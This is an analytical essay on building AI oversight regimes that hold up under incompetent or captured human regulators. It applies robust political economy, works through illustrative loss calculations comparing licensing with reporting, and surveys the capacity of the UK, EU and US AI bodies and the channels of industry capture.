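# Designing AI oversight institutions that survive incompetent or self-interested overseers

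## Judging institutions by how they perform under weak overseers

In AI oversight, people outside AI developers check what those developers do. The overseer may be an agency, a court, a minister or a private evaluator. An oversight regime is the set of rules, powers and bodies through which overseers act. Most proposals for such regimes describe what a well-informed, well-intentioned overseer would do with the proposed powers. Robust political economy, a small field between economics and political theory, studies which institutions still work when the people in them have limited knowledge and pursue their own interests.

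A law might bar companies from releasing a highly capable AI model until a federal official approves it. A competent official would have staff test the model, question the company about anything the tests leave unresolved, and then approve the model if it is safe or block it if it is dangerous. An honest but incompetent official, who cannot tell a sound safety argument from a well-presented one and has too few staff to run independent tests, would approve some dangerous models (a wrongful release) and delay some safe ones for months (a wrongful block). Which models were approved would depend heavily on luck. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) makes this point about a proposed US release gate, arguing that it binds only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models.

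Finally, suppose the official understands the models well and hopes for a job at one of the companies. The official approves that company's applications in a week and stalls its rivals' applications over missing documents. The statute has not changed, but it lets this official do damage that nobody could do without it, because it creates the approvals that the official can trade for a job.

### From Hume's knave to robust statistics

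Hume's *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741) endorsed a maxim that nearly every later writer in the tradition quotes. It holds that whoever designs a system of government should suppose every man "a knave" who pursues only private interest, and should arrange the offices so that this interest serves the public. Hume thought it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact, and he explained this by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains individuals, but members of a party win their own side's approval by serving its interest, and majority voting turns the interest of most members into the conduct of the whole body. Hume also noticed that power held by one person, as the Crown's was, varies with the holder's ambition, capacity and courage. No fixed grant of power therefore suits every holder, which is the difficulty with the three officials above.

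Hume worried about knaves, who knowingly serve themselves. Two centuries later, the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek raised the problem of ignorance, which would defeat even perfectly honest planners. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the facts an economic planner needs never exist in one place. People hold them as scattered and often contradictory fragments, many of them about "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as an idle machine, a half-empty ship or a surplus stock. A central board cannot collect such facts as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in ways that matter to the decision.

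Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts. An AI overseer needs both scientific knowledge and knowledge of what is happening inside particular companies. An agency can know how to test models for dangerous abilities, but it learns what an engineer noticed in last week's training run only if someone at the company passes it on.

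The other half of the modern theory is public choice, which James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed from the 1950s. This research programme applies economists' assumptions about behaviour to voters, politicians and bureaucrats. In *Politics Without Romance*, Buchanan (2003) recalled that it was a reaction to economists who had catalogued the ways in which markets fall short of an ideal and presumed that government would correct each of them perfectly. They were, in his view, comparing real markets with an idealised government. He accepted that officials act from many motives and may serve the general interest to a degree, but he thought that ordinary incentives still influence people who take public office, as well as those who want something from them. Where government can grant a valuable privilege, groups will spend resources competing for it, which economists call rent seeking, and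 what the losers spend is wasted.

Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan argued that a designer should plan for the knave rather than the average official, even if motives are mixed. They gave two reasons in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules*. One is an analogy with hiring a builder. Someone hiring a builder checks the builder's reputation and rejects anyone who seems likely to cheat, but still has a lawyer draft the contract as though the builder were a rogue, because contracts exist to protect against that possibility.

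Their other answer is that planning for average behaviour underestimates the average harm when harm grows faster than the misbehaviour causing it. Suppose half of all monopolists restrict output to maximise profit, and the other half, out of public spirit, produce as much as a competitive industry would. With a straight-line demand curve, the loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall in output. If each profit-maximiser causes a loss of 100, a monopolist with the average shortfall, half as large, would cause a loss of 25. But the average loss is 50, twice as much, because half of the monopolists cause a loss of 100 and the others cause none.

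The result holds only if each further decline in conduct does more harm than the last. That seems plausible for a release gate, where a slightly lax official lets through slightly risky models and a very lax one might let through one that causes a catastrophe. But a drafter would have to argue it separately for each power. Brennan and Buchanan also concede that restrictive rules sometimes stop well-meaning officials from doing good.

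David Levy, an economist at George Mason University, found the same trade-off in statistics. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, is the most precise unbiased method when errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Robust methods, which tolerate a few wild observations, are slightly less precise when errors are normal, but least squares can do worse than they do by an arbitrarily large margin when errors are not (Levy 2002, *Robust Institutions*). For example, the readings 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 have an average and a median (middle value) of 10. If a clerk enters one of the 10s as 1,000, the average jumps to 208 but the median stays at 10.

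Levy carried the idea over to institutions as follows. An institution I rests on a design theory τ, a set of beliefs about how the people in it will behave, and U measures how well it performs. The institution is robust if some finite number m puts a ceiling on the loss when the theory turns out to be false:

U(I | τ) − U(I | not τ) ≤ m

For Levy a design theory fails when it omits something that matters. His example is central planning, whose theorists assumed that planners would set prices in the public interest and left the planners' own interests out of the model. For the approval law, τ is the belief that the official is able and honest. (Andrew Farrant (2004), in *Robust Institutions: The Logic of Levy?*, replied that institutions are only ever contingently robust, one of several objections to worst-case reasoning that any practical test has to meet.)

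### Two problems and two cases

Levy's definition doesn't specify which beliefs a designer should doubt. In *Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy*, Boettke and Leeson (2004) named two, the assumptions of benevolence and omniscience, and observed that earlier writers had tended to relax them one at a time. Adam Smith and Hume assumed that people were selfish. Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, arguing against advocates of socialist planning, granted that the planners had good intentions and asked only how they would know what to do. Boettke and Leeson held that a robust system must cope with both failings. In AI oversight, a knowledge problem arises when the overseer lacks, and may be unable to obtain, the information needed for a good decision, and an incentive problem arises when the overseer gains by deciding against the public interest.

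They also distinguished two ways of arguing for an institution. The easy case assumes the ideal conditions for the institution to work. It proves little, since almost any arrangement works when people are fully informed and well-meaning. An honest advocate argues the hard case, showing how much of the institution's value remains when conditions are less than ideal or, at the extreme, as bad as possible.

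A critic can also assume that the overseers are able and honest, and check whether the institution still fails. According to Boettke and Leeson, Mises did this with socialist planning. He granted the planners good will, all the technical knowledge of the age and a complete inventory of resources. He still concluded that without private ownership of the means of production there would be no market prices for them, and so no rational way to choose among their uses. This kind of argument is also useful in AI policy. If a release rule would fail even under an able and honest official, for example because the danger arises while the company is using the model internally before release, critics don't need to argue about the official's character.

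Leeson and Subrick (2006), in *Robust political economy*, then defined the approach in general terms. An arrangement is robust if it can still improve social welfare when people's motives and information depart from the ideal. They traced the study of bad information to Mises and Hayek and the study of bad motives to Buchanan and Tullock.

In practice the two problems interact. An official who cannot evaluate a model depends on the developer to explain it, and the developer chooses what to explain. The people who design constraints on self-interested officials also have a serious knowledge problem, as Nick Cowen (2016) notes in his *Introduction* to a symposium on the field, and this should worry anyone drafting a statute.

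### The symmetry rule

The political economist Mark Pennington turned these ideas into a rule for comparing institutions. In *Robust Political Economy* (2011), he complained that economists who admit that governments fail still hold markets to a stricter standard. His target was Joseph Stiglitz, who had written that a full corrective policy would require much more information than was available but who, on Pennington's reading, still trusted regulators to improve on the market. In *Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets* (2017), Pennington called the remedy "analytical symmetry". Anyone who favours an arrangement has to explain how and why it will suffer less from ignorance and selfishness than the alternatives, instead of showing that these faults cause failure under one arrangement and assuming them away under another. They also have to compare real arrangements with each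 other, never with an ideal.

Anyone who assumes that AI companies misjudge their models or put profit before safety must accept that regulators may be just as ignorant and self-interested. Likewise, anyone who wants to leave release decisions to the companies because regulators are slow and political has to explain why the companies will judge any better.

In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, sent US Senate leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition wrote that AI companies have repeatedly broken the public's trust and have not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents, and it asked that government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. This account of the companies may be right, but under the symmetry rule it supports only half of the conclusion,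 because the letter gives no reason to expect a federal standard-setter to know more or resist pressure better. Two of the coalition's other requests better address this problem. Mandatory independent audits would give the government a source of information other than the companies, and a federal floor that states may exceed would keep a weak federal overseer from being the only one.

Symmetry allows for officials and executives to behave differently. In a 2026 account of public choice for Econlib, Michael Munger stresses that motives are mixed in both settings, and that analysts should look for the source of any difference in the rules of each. A bureaucrat gets little feedback from profit and loss but has strong reasons to protect a budget, a staff and a jurisdiction. Cowen acknowledges that the evidence does not show political actors to be as self-interested as market actors, but answers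 that the method only needs self-interest to be a danger worth guarding against. The journal article *Reapplying Behavioral Symmetry* extends the rule from motives to thinking. If ordinary people have cognitive biases that justify intervention, the experts who design the intervention may have them too.

Pennington also distinguishes a lack of data, which people can fix by searching, from what he calls radical ignorance, in which people do not know what they do not know and so cannot search for it. More staff and reports help an AI overseer get missing data. The best an institution can offer against radical ignorance is a way to notice mistakes and reverse them.

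### The instruments, and how they go wrong

Three instruments recur in proposals for AI oversight.

- **Licensing** forbids a developer to train or release a model without the overseer's approval. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note, would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.
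- **Evaluation mandates** oblige developers to have their models or safety practices tested, by government or by outside evaluators, and need not give anyone the power to stop a release. The Washington Examiner, in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported one example from July 2026, a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.
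- **Compute reporting** obliges companies to tell government about training runs, or clusters of computer chips, above a set size. It gives the overseer early notice of who is building what, and on its own it blocks nothing.

Any of these powers is open to capture, in which an overseer comes to serve some or all of the firms it oversees at the public's expense. This can happen without bribery. Munger describes the usual mechanism, in which a few organised firms each stand to gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while millions of people each lose too little to organise against it. The firms' lobbyists also meet officials repeatedly, while voters do not. The theory is not enough to determine what a particular firm wants. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. A firm might do that because it fears an accident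 or because a licence would keep out competitors.

How much harm a captured or mistaken overseer can do depends partly on how many other overseers there are. In a centralized design, one body has the final say over an oversight task. In a polycentric design, which Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied in the field, several bodies with independent authority oversee the same activity under some shared rules. Pennington favours dispersed power because a central body's errors have wider effects and because people can leave an arrangement that exploits them. The second reason applies poorly to AI, because a developer can move to a lenient jurisdiction while the people at risk from its models may be unable to avoid them.

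A drafter can reasonably demand graceful degradation from any of these designs, meaning that a regime loses value gradually as its overseers get worse and does not end up much worse than having no regime. Boettke and Leeson set a higher standard, since they want a robust system to keep performing well. Graceful degradation also adds to Levy's ceiling on losses by comparing the worst outcome with having no regime.

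In an invented example where having no regime is worth 0, an ambitious regime is worth 120 under an honest official and −200 under a corrupt one, while a more modest regime is worth 100 and −5. The ambitious regime is better on average than the modest one only if the chance of a corrupt official is below about 9 per cent.

### Separating the test from its usual conclusion

Most people who use this test are classical liberals, and most of them find that markets and limited government pass it. Boettke and Leeson conclude that liberalism is robust and socialism is fragile. Pennington, in a reply to critics, argues that decentralising power down to the individual is the best way to meet the test. Cowen (2024) writes in *Robust Against Whom?* that many critics suspect the premises already assume the conclusion.

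Cowen separates the framework from Pennington's case for markets and notes that one can use it to defend quite different institutions, provided the defence considers how they perform in the worst case. Todd Zywicki (2021), in *Regulatory Robustness*, applies the framework to regulation. He contrasts it with an "optimization" approach, whose adherents pick well-qualified people, shield them from political and economic pressure, give them information and expect solutions.

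The tradition's confidence in markets rests on prices, which carry dispersed knowledge, and on exit, which disciplines anyone who behaves badly. The conclusion should stay open for AI because someone harmed by a dangerous model may never have dealt with its developer. In that case, the developer pays no price that reflects the harm, and the victim has no relationship to leave. Pennington himself includes costs to third parties among his criteria for judging institutions, and he reserves a limited number of tasks for non-market bodies where competition may not be possible. Symmetry also means judging the option of having no regime by its hard case, which is a developer that misjudges its own model, or understands the danger and releases the model anyway.

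## How to test a proposed regime against bad overseers

A drafter can turn the demand for graceful degradation into a test with five steps.

1. List every power the regime creates, including minor ones such as setting deadlines, granting exemptions and demanding documents.
2. For each power, write down what happens if an overseer uses it badly, and what happens if nobody uses it at all.
3. Work out the result under a competent and honest overseer, an honest but ignorant one, and a self-serving one.
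4. Compare each result with having no regime.
5. Check whether anyone can undo the damage, and how quickly.

Unused powers are easy to overlook. Suppose a law requires approval before release, but Congress never funds the office that grants it. Whatever the character of the official, the outcome depends on whether the statute treats silence as approval or refusal. If silence means approval, companies release the same models as before, although the public may now believe that someone has checked them. If it means refusal, companies can't release any models.

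The third step is to apply Boettke and Leeson's hard case twice, once assuming ignorant overseers and once assuming self-interested ones, because a remedy for one problem may do nothing about the other. For example, more technical staff would help an honest official who cannot follow a safety argument, but they would also help a corrupt official work out which approvals are worth the most.

The last step follows from Pennington's criterion that institutions should let people learn from unforeseen mistakes and should limit errors that affect a whole society. An official who delays a safe model can approve it next month. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), and a company cannot get back a trade secret that an official has leaked.

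### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. They show how the method works and are not estimates of anything. The average loss per model is

Loss = p·m·D + (1 − p)·b·C + A

where p is the share of models that are dangerous, m is the chance of a wrongful release when a model is dangerous, and D is the cost of that release. For safe models, b is the chance of a wrongful block and C is its cost. A is the harm from abuse of power, such as favouritism or retaliation.

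Suppose that 5 per cent of models are dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, and that delaying a safe one causes a loss of 4. With no regime, companies release everything, so m is 1, b and A are 0, and the loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5.0. A competent licensing official lets through a tenth of the dangerous models and delays a twentieth of the safe ones. The loss is 0.5 from wrongful releases plus 0.19 from wrongful blocks, or 0.69. The table shows the other cases and a regime in which companies only have to report to the overseer.

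| Overseer | Licensing (m, b, A) | Loss | Reporting only (m, b, A) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 0.69 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 2.5 |
| Ignorant | 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 4.14 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 4.0 |
| Self-serving | 0.9, 0.5, 2 | 8.4 | 0.95, 0, 0.3 | 5.05 |
| No regime | | 5.0 | | 5.0 |

An overseer who only receives reports cannot block anything, so b is 0. Reports prevent a dangerous release only when a warning persuades the company to stop or someone with other legal powers to step in.

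Bad overseers can still misuse reports. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes that AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches in their internal systems to a government coordinator, and lists ways the coordinator could misuse its position. Officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, press companies to work with intelligence services, demand backdoors, or retaliate against companies that have fallen out of political favour. A hostile government could also inherit a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily under a friendlier one. Mehta's coordinator would also set safety requirements, so a regime with reporting alone should give officials less power to abuse. This is why A is set at 0.3 for reporting and 2 for licensing, though the exact numbers are guesses.

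Licensing loses some of its benefit but still helps when the official is merely ignorant, since 4.14 is better than 5.0. It fails badly when the official is self-serving. Reporting does much less good than licensing when the official is competent, but in the worst case it is only 1 per cent worse than no regime.

The self-serving official would make licensing worse than nothing even without the abuse term. Stopping one dangerous model in ten saves 0.5, while delaying half of the safe ones costs 1.9. In general, a regime is better than none only if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes:

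p·(1 − m)·D > (1 − p)·b·C + A

Now suppose the drafter expects the overseer to be either competent or self-serving, and let q be the probability that it is self-serving. The expected loss is 0.69 + 7.71q under licensing and 2.5 + 2.55q under reporting. Licensing is better when q is below about 0.35, and reporting is better when q is above that. Licensing remains better than no regime until q reaches about 0.56. To choose between licensing and reporting, the drafter therefore only needs to judge whether q is clearly above or below about a third.

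C is the loss from a delay of some months, and it would be a mistake to use the same figure for a permanent ban. At C = 4, refusing every model would produce a loss of only 3.8, less than having no regime, so under the formula the best choice would be to stop AI development altogether.

The regime may also raise the share of dangerous models, p, if companies expect an official to check their models and so check them less carefully themselves. Mehta concedes a related risk, that official-looking safety metrics could give false assurance. In the example, if less careful checking raised p from 5 to about 6.5 per cent, licensing under an ignorant official would be no better than the original situation without a regime.

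### How the stakes change the answer

If a dangerous release causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100 and nothing else changes, the expected loss with no regime is 50. With licensing, it is 5.19 under the competent official and 48.9 under the self-serving one. With reporting, it is 25 under the competent official and 47.8 under the self-serving one. Reporting becomes the better choice only when the chance that the official is self-serving exceeds about 0.95.

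The reason is that a self-serving overseer misses nearly all of the dangerous models under either regime, so the harm from those models is almost the same. But a competent official with the power to block prevents far more harm than one without it, and that difference grows with D. The extra harm that the self-serving official does with a licence, 3.9 in delays and abuse, does not change. Licensing even passes the comparison with no regime in this case, because catching one dangerous model in ten is now worth 5.

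People can agree about how corruptible officials are and still disagree about licensing, because they disagree about how much damage a dangerous model would do. It would help if they argued about the damage directly.

This result depends on A staying fixed, which is doubtful. If AI models are powerful enough for a dangerous one to do ten times as much harm, the right to decide who may release them is probably worth more to a corrupt official too. If A also rises tenfold, to 20 for licensing and 3 for reporting, the crossing point falls from 0.95 to about 0.55, and the loss from licensing under a self-serving official is 66.9, compared with 50 under no regime. High stakes strengthen the case both for a power to block releases and for limiting what else its holder can do with it.

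Experts disagree widely about extreme risk from AI. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a forecasting study in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differ by a factor of about 100.

### What an ignorant but benevolent regulator can guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, study one row of the table, the honest overseer who knows less than the developer. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. The developer raises its level l, which might stand for the computing power used to train an AI system, and nobody can lower it afterwards. The developer learns about the harms as the level rises. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, how fast, or whether there is anything to learn.

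At any given belief, the developer wants to go further than the regulator does, because it does not bear all of the harm or because it captures more than its share of the gains. The regulator can set a charge φ(l) for stopping at each level, and an infinite charge amounts to a ban. It looks for the schedule that gives the best result under the least favourable learning process:

max over φ, min over learning processes, of E[V(μ, l) + φ(l)]

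Here μ is the developer's belief, when it stops, that the technology is beneficial, and V is the value to the regulator of stopping at that belief.

Under the best schedule, the developer pays a fixed fee to take part, then develops the technology at no further charge up to a hard cap. The cap is the level that maximises the combined payoff of developer and regulator, given their shared initial beliefs. Whatever the developer later learns, the regulator does at least as well as if the developer had learned nothing and gone straight to the cap.

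The proof first shows that no schedule can guarantee more than this, because the developer might learn nothing. It then shows that learning never hurts the regulator under the cap, because a developer that stops early must have become pessimistic, and a regulator who is always more cautious than the developer would also want to stop.

A tax that rises steadily with l does not give this protection. The danger is what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, holding the same belief, would stop. In the worst case, the developer is watching for bad news that has not come, and each period without a disaster makes it just confident enough to continue.

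In a simple version of one of their examples, the developer gains 1 per level if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful. A developer that is 51 per cent confident the technology is beneficial expects to gain 0.02 per level, so it never wants to stop raising the level. If society also suffers a harm that grows with the square of the level, its expected loss grows without limit as the level rises. A hard cap on the level works because the regulator does not have to tell justified confidence from weak confidence.

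If the regulator is also learning, it gets the best guarantee from a cap that changes with its beliefs, which is an argument for paying for expertise. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the model to learning that comes from waiting. The best policy there is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology can scale in each period. The regulator sets it at the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. The guarantee holds for any learning process and for a broad class of developers' preferences. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later, so it works without a credible promise to stick to it.

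In the general model of pollution-like harms in *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026), a fixed quantity is the best policy for a regulator who knows the average benefit of reducing the harm but not how that benefit varies with the industry's costs. Under a flexible payment scheme, firms might cut back least when the benefit is largest. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also find that taxes fall short when the regulator cannot observe what developers believe about the risks. They propose that the regulator choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use the trial's results to decide on release or withdrawal.

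These regulators are all benevolent. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that their regulator's preferences represent those of wider society, and they leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. Their result is a strong answer to the knowledge problem, but it doesn't address the incentive problem.

Replacing the regulator in the model with a worse one shows where the regime is vulnerable. The guarantee depends on the regulator's starting beliefs, so a regulator who is badly wrong about the risks will set the cap at the wrong level. Favouritism cannot arise in a model with one developer, but if there were several, a self-serving regulator could freeze the cap at the level a favoured company has just reached, so that no rival could overtake it. Even so, a published cap that applies to everyone gives officials less discretion to trade for favours than separate decisions on each AI model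 would, and outsiders can see when the cap changes. An adaptive cap restores some of that discretion.

### Which bad conduct counts

Some objections to worst-case design should change how a drafter runs the test. Cowen argues in *Robust Against Whom?* that the result depends on which bad conduct the designer has in mind. If that conduct is worse than ignorance and ordinary self-interest, Cowen suggests, a minimal state may be less robust than some conservative or social democratic alternatives.

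The objection is correct, and it applies to the example above, which varies the overseer's character but not the companies'. Suppose the companies are also more reckless, so that 10 per cent of models are dangerous instead of 5. With D back at 100, the point at which reporting overtakes licensing moves from 0.35 to about 0.56. A drafter who worries only about bad officials will tend to give officials too little power over bad companies. Farrant, in a 2004 critique of Levy, sensibly demands that anyone designing for robustness state which disaster the safeguards are for. In practice this means repeating the third step with a developer that hides test results, and perhaps again with a developer and an overseer who collude.

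### Who enforces the safeguards

Buchanan wanted constitutional rules to restrain officials, but *Are Two Knaves Better than One?* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) argues that he quietly assumed angels would write and enforce them. His favourite comparisons were with fences, railings and a muzzle on a pet tiger, which keep working whoever is in charge, but a legal rule works only if someone applies it. The paper quotes Buchanan's own co-author, Tullock, who objected that "whatever enforces them is itself unbounded". John Stuart Mill had made the point in 1861, comparing political checks to a bridle, which cannot steer a horse without a rider.

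On their reading, Hume avoided the problem by assuming knaves at every level. Parliament as a body wanted to take all power from the Crown, but any single member could gain by siding with the Crown for a reward. Members' private greed thus restrained their collective greed. This arrangement had grown out of centuries of bargaining between rivals, without anyone designing it, and Hume thought it the best available because nobody could remove the vices. Removing only some of them might make things worse by weakening the checks on those that remained.

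James Mill, John Stuart Mill's father, thought this too hopeful and expected one party to eventually dominate the others. The historian Thomas Macaulay replied that the parties' selfishness would stop them from colluding for long.

A drafter can partly answer Farrant and Paganelli by adding every safeguard to the list of powers and testing it like the rest. For example, a law might forbid officials to use safety reports for any other purpose. If the department that receives the reports also enforces the ban, a self-serving department head can ignore it, so the drafter should not reduce A because of it. If a company can take the department to court, or an inspector who answers to a rival branch of government can publish findings, the safeguard no longer depends on the department head's honesty.

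Dividing oversight among people with different interests does not settle who oversees the overseers, since judges and inspectors can fail too. The regime no longer needs one honest enforcer, but it relies on the hope that they will not all fail in the same direction. Hume admired a rivalry that arose by accident over centuries of bargaining. AI legislation is needed sooner, so somebody will have to design that rivalry. More overseers are not always better, because if all of them must approve a model, each one adds a chance of wrongly blocking it.

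### Crowding out public spirit

Another objection is that a constitution designed for knaves tends to crowd out civic virtue. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) point out that the usual case for strict constitutions leaves out this effect on character. In a well-known example, six day-care centres in Haifa began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late, apparently because they now regarded lateness as something they could pay for.

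In a survey co-written by Frey, laboratory and field studies from many countries show that outside incentives weaken people's own motivation in some settings and strengthen it in others. In specific cases, this change in motivation can outweigh the ordinary effect of the incentive. In a laboratory experiment on contracts, Bohnet and Frey found that people kept their agreements when enforcement was strong and when it was weak, but not when it was in between. Weak enforcement encouraged trustworthiness, while middling enforcement undermined it and wasn't strict enough to make people keep their agreements without it.

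These findings come from parents and experimental subjects, not regulators, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it would be in an AI agency. The formula shows how large it would have to be to matter. Suppose the chance of a self-serving licensing official is 20 per cent, and strict monitoring would cut the harm from abuse from 2 to 0.5. With D at 100, the monitoring stops being worth having if the resentment it causes raises that chance above about 25 per cent. The margin is narrow, so a drafter should take the objection seriously.

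The objection is stronger against some safeguards than others. Close supervision, fines and constant paperwork make honest officials feel distrusted. Giving an office fewer powers, or letting companies appeal its decisions, limits the damage a bad official can do without subjecting good ones to closer supervision. Some defenders of Hume's maxim also argue that politics corrupts people anyway, and that firm limits help them stay honest.

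### The charge that the test favours doing nothing

Worst-case reasoning can look like a pretext for opposing every new power. Andrew Gamble made a version of this charge against Pennington in *A Not Quite Robust Enough Political Economy* (2016), calling his argument "incoherently conservative" for defending whatever exists because it must have evolved. The state evolved alongside the market, so by that reasoning it deserves the same deference.

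Worst-case reasoning does not in itself favour inaction, because having no regime is also one of the options under test. In several of the examples in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, leaving the developer alone is the policy with an unlimited worst-case loss.

But the charge is right about the mathematician John von Neumann's minimax rule, to which Levy traces robust thinking. The rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example with D at 100, the worst outcomes are 8.4 for licensing, 5.05 for reporting and 5.0 for no regime. Few people would want a legislature to follow the rule here, because it would choose no regime to avoid a possible extra loss of 0.05 and give up the 2.5 that reporting would save under a competent overseer.

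Graceful degradation avoids this by requiring only that a regime not end up *much* worse than none, and reporting meets that requirement. Someone who wants a stricter rule but cannot put probabilities on the types of overseer can use minimax regret. An option's regret for a type of overseer is how much worse it does than the best option for that type, and the rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 4.31 for no regime, 3.4 for licensing and 1.81 for reporting, so the rule selects reporting. If D is 1,000 and the other figures stay the same, the largest regrets are 44.81 for no regime, 1.1 for licensing and 19.81 for reporting, so the rule selects licensing.

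## What is known about the knowledge and motives of AI overseers

Anyone who applies the test has to judge which kind of overseer a regime is likely to get. There is good public evidence about the staff, money and legal powers of the main AI overseers, but much less about their motives.

### Staff, money and access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the science ministry, is the best-equipped overseer. It reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. It tests leading models before release. An August 2026 AISI job notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, lists most salaries at £65,000 to £145,000. At the top grade, a technical allowance makes up nearly half the salary. The hiring team builds simulated networks for models to attack,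 and measures how well models work on their own and carry out AI research.

AISI has little power to match this expertise. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* noted in autumn 2025 that the UK had no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and AISI attributes its early access to models to close collaboration with companies. A developer that stopped cooperating could presumably withhold its next model from AISI until release.

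Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that from 2 August the EU AI Office could demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for companies that do not comply. Its evaluation unit had 36 people. Shortly before, the Commission had told the European Parliament that the whole office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forkast has since reported a drive to hire 40 contract staff, paralegals as well as technologists, for a total of about 165. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200.

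In autumn 2025 the office's job notices offered between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, and its funding was €46.5 million, less than half of what AISI started with. It can hire only EU citizens, and Transformer found that recruitment took so long that candidates took other jobs while they waited. At least two of its staff had left for AISI. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Written questions are a sensible start for a small office, but the answers contain the company's account of a model, not the office's own measurements.

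The US centre, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April it got a new director, who lost the job within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. Companies share details of their models with it under voluntary commitments. In June, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) described a bill, just advanced by a House committee, that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that the strength of a US release gate would depend on this office.

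None of these bodies can learn from laboratory tests how a company's staff use a stronger model internally, or which warnings managers overruled. To learn this, an overseer needs documents, interviews or an employee willing to talk.

### How the companies' knowledge becomes the overseer's

Pay is the simplest reason expertise stays in the companies. According to Transformer, technical workers at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures, and even $1 million is about five times AISI's top salary. The companies also own the unreleased models and the records of how they trained them, so an engineer who leaves for government starts to fall behind.

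Universities are only a partial substitute. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024 about industry influence on US policy. Several said that academics who study large models often depend on AI companies for computing power or funding.

Officials who know they lack knowledge ask the people who have it, but *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper on technology regulation, notes that those people have interests of their own. They can serve those interests without lying. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies withheld facts about their training data while offering officials well-chosen examples of responsible use. Companies also influenced which measurements counted as evidence of safety. A former congressional staffer said companies liked to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy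 with the military, which knows far more of the relevant statistics and can always produce others. Another interviewee said some executives dismissed outside experts as out of date and said that anyone who really built AI would not be afraid of it.

In the worked example, the ignorant official let through 60 per cent of dangerous models and delayed 30 per cent of safe ones. An official who learns mainly from developers will probably make fewer mistakes that hurt developers and more that help them. Suppose this official lets through 80 per cent of dangerous models and delays 5 per cent of safe ones. The loss rises only from 4.14 to 4.19, but nearly all of it now comes from releasing dangerous models. If each dangerous release counts as a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the same change in error rates raises the overall loss from 31.1 to 40.2.

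An overseer can also hire from AI companies, as AISI has done. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who also advises the prime minister on AI, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. People with this background know what to ask. A career in industry is not evidence of bias, but they may share the industry's assumptions or hope to return to it. One interviewee compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s because so few credible experts were both independent of the industry and unlikely to want a job there later.

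### Pressure for weak rules

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that both results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. They showed interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The interviewees came mostly from US government, universities and advocacy groups, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time.

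| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture: funding and shaping research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture: influence through the press | 7 |

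Only four of the 17 experts named donations and gifts. Most of the 17 worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. They mentioned exemptions written for particular companies and attempts to move legal duties from model developers to the businesses that deploy the models. But most did not think companies had already captured US policy.

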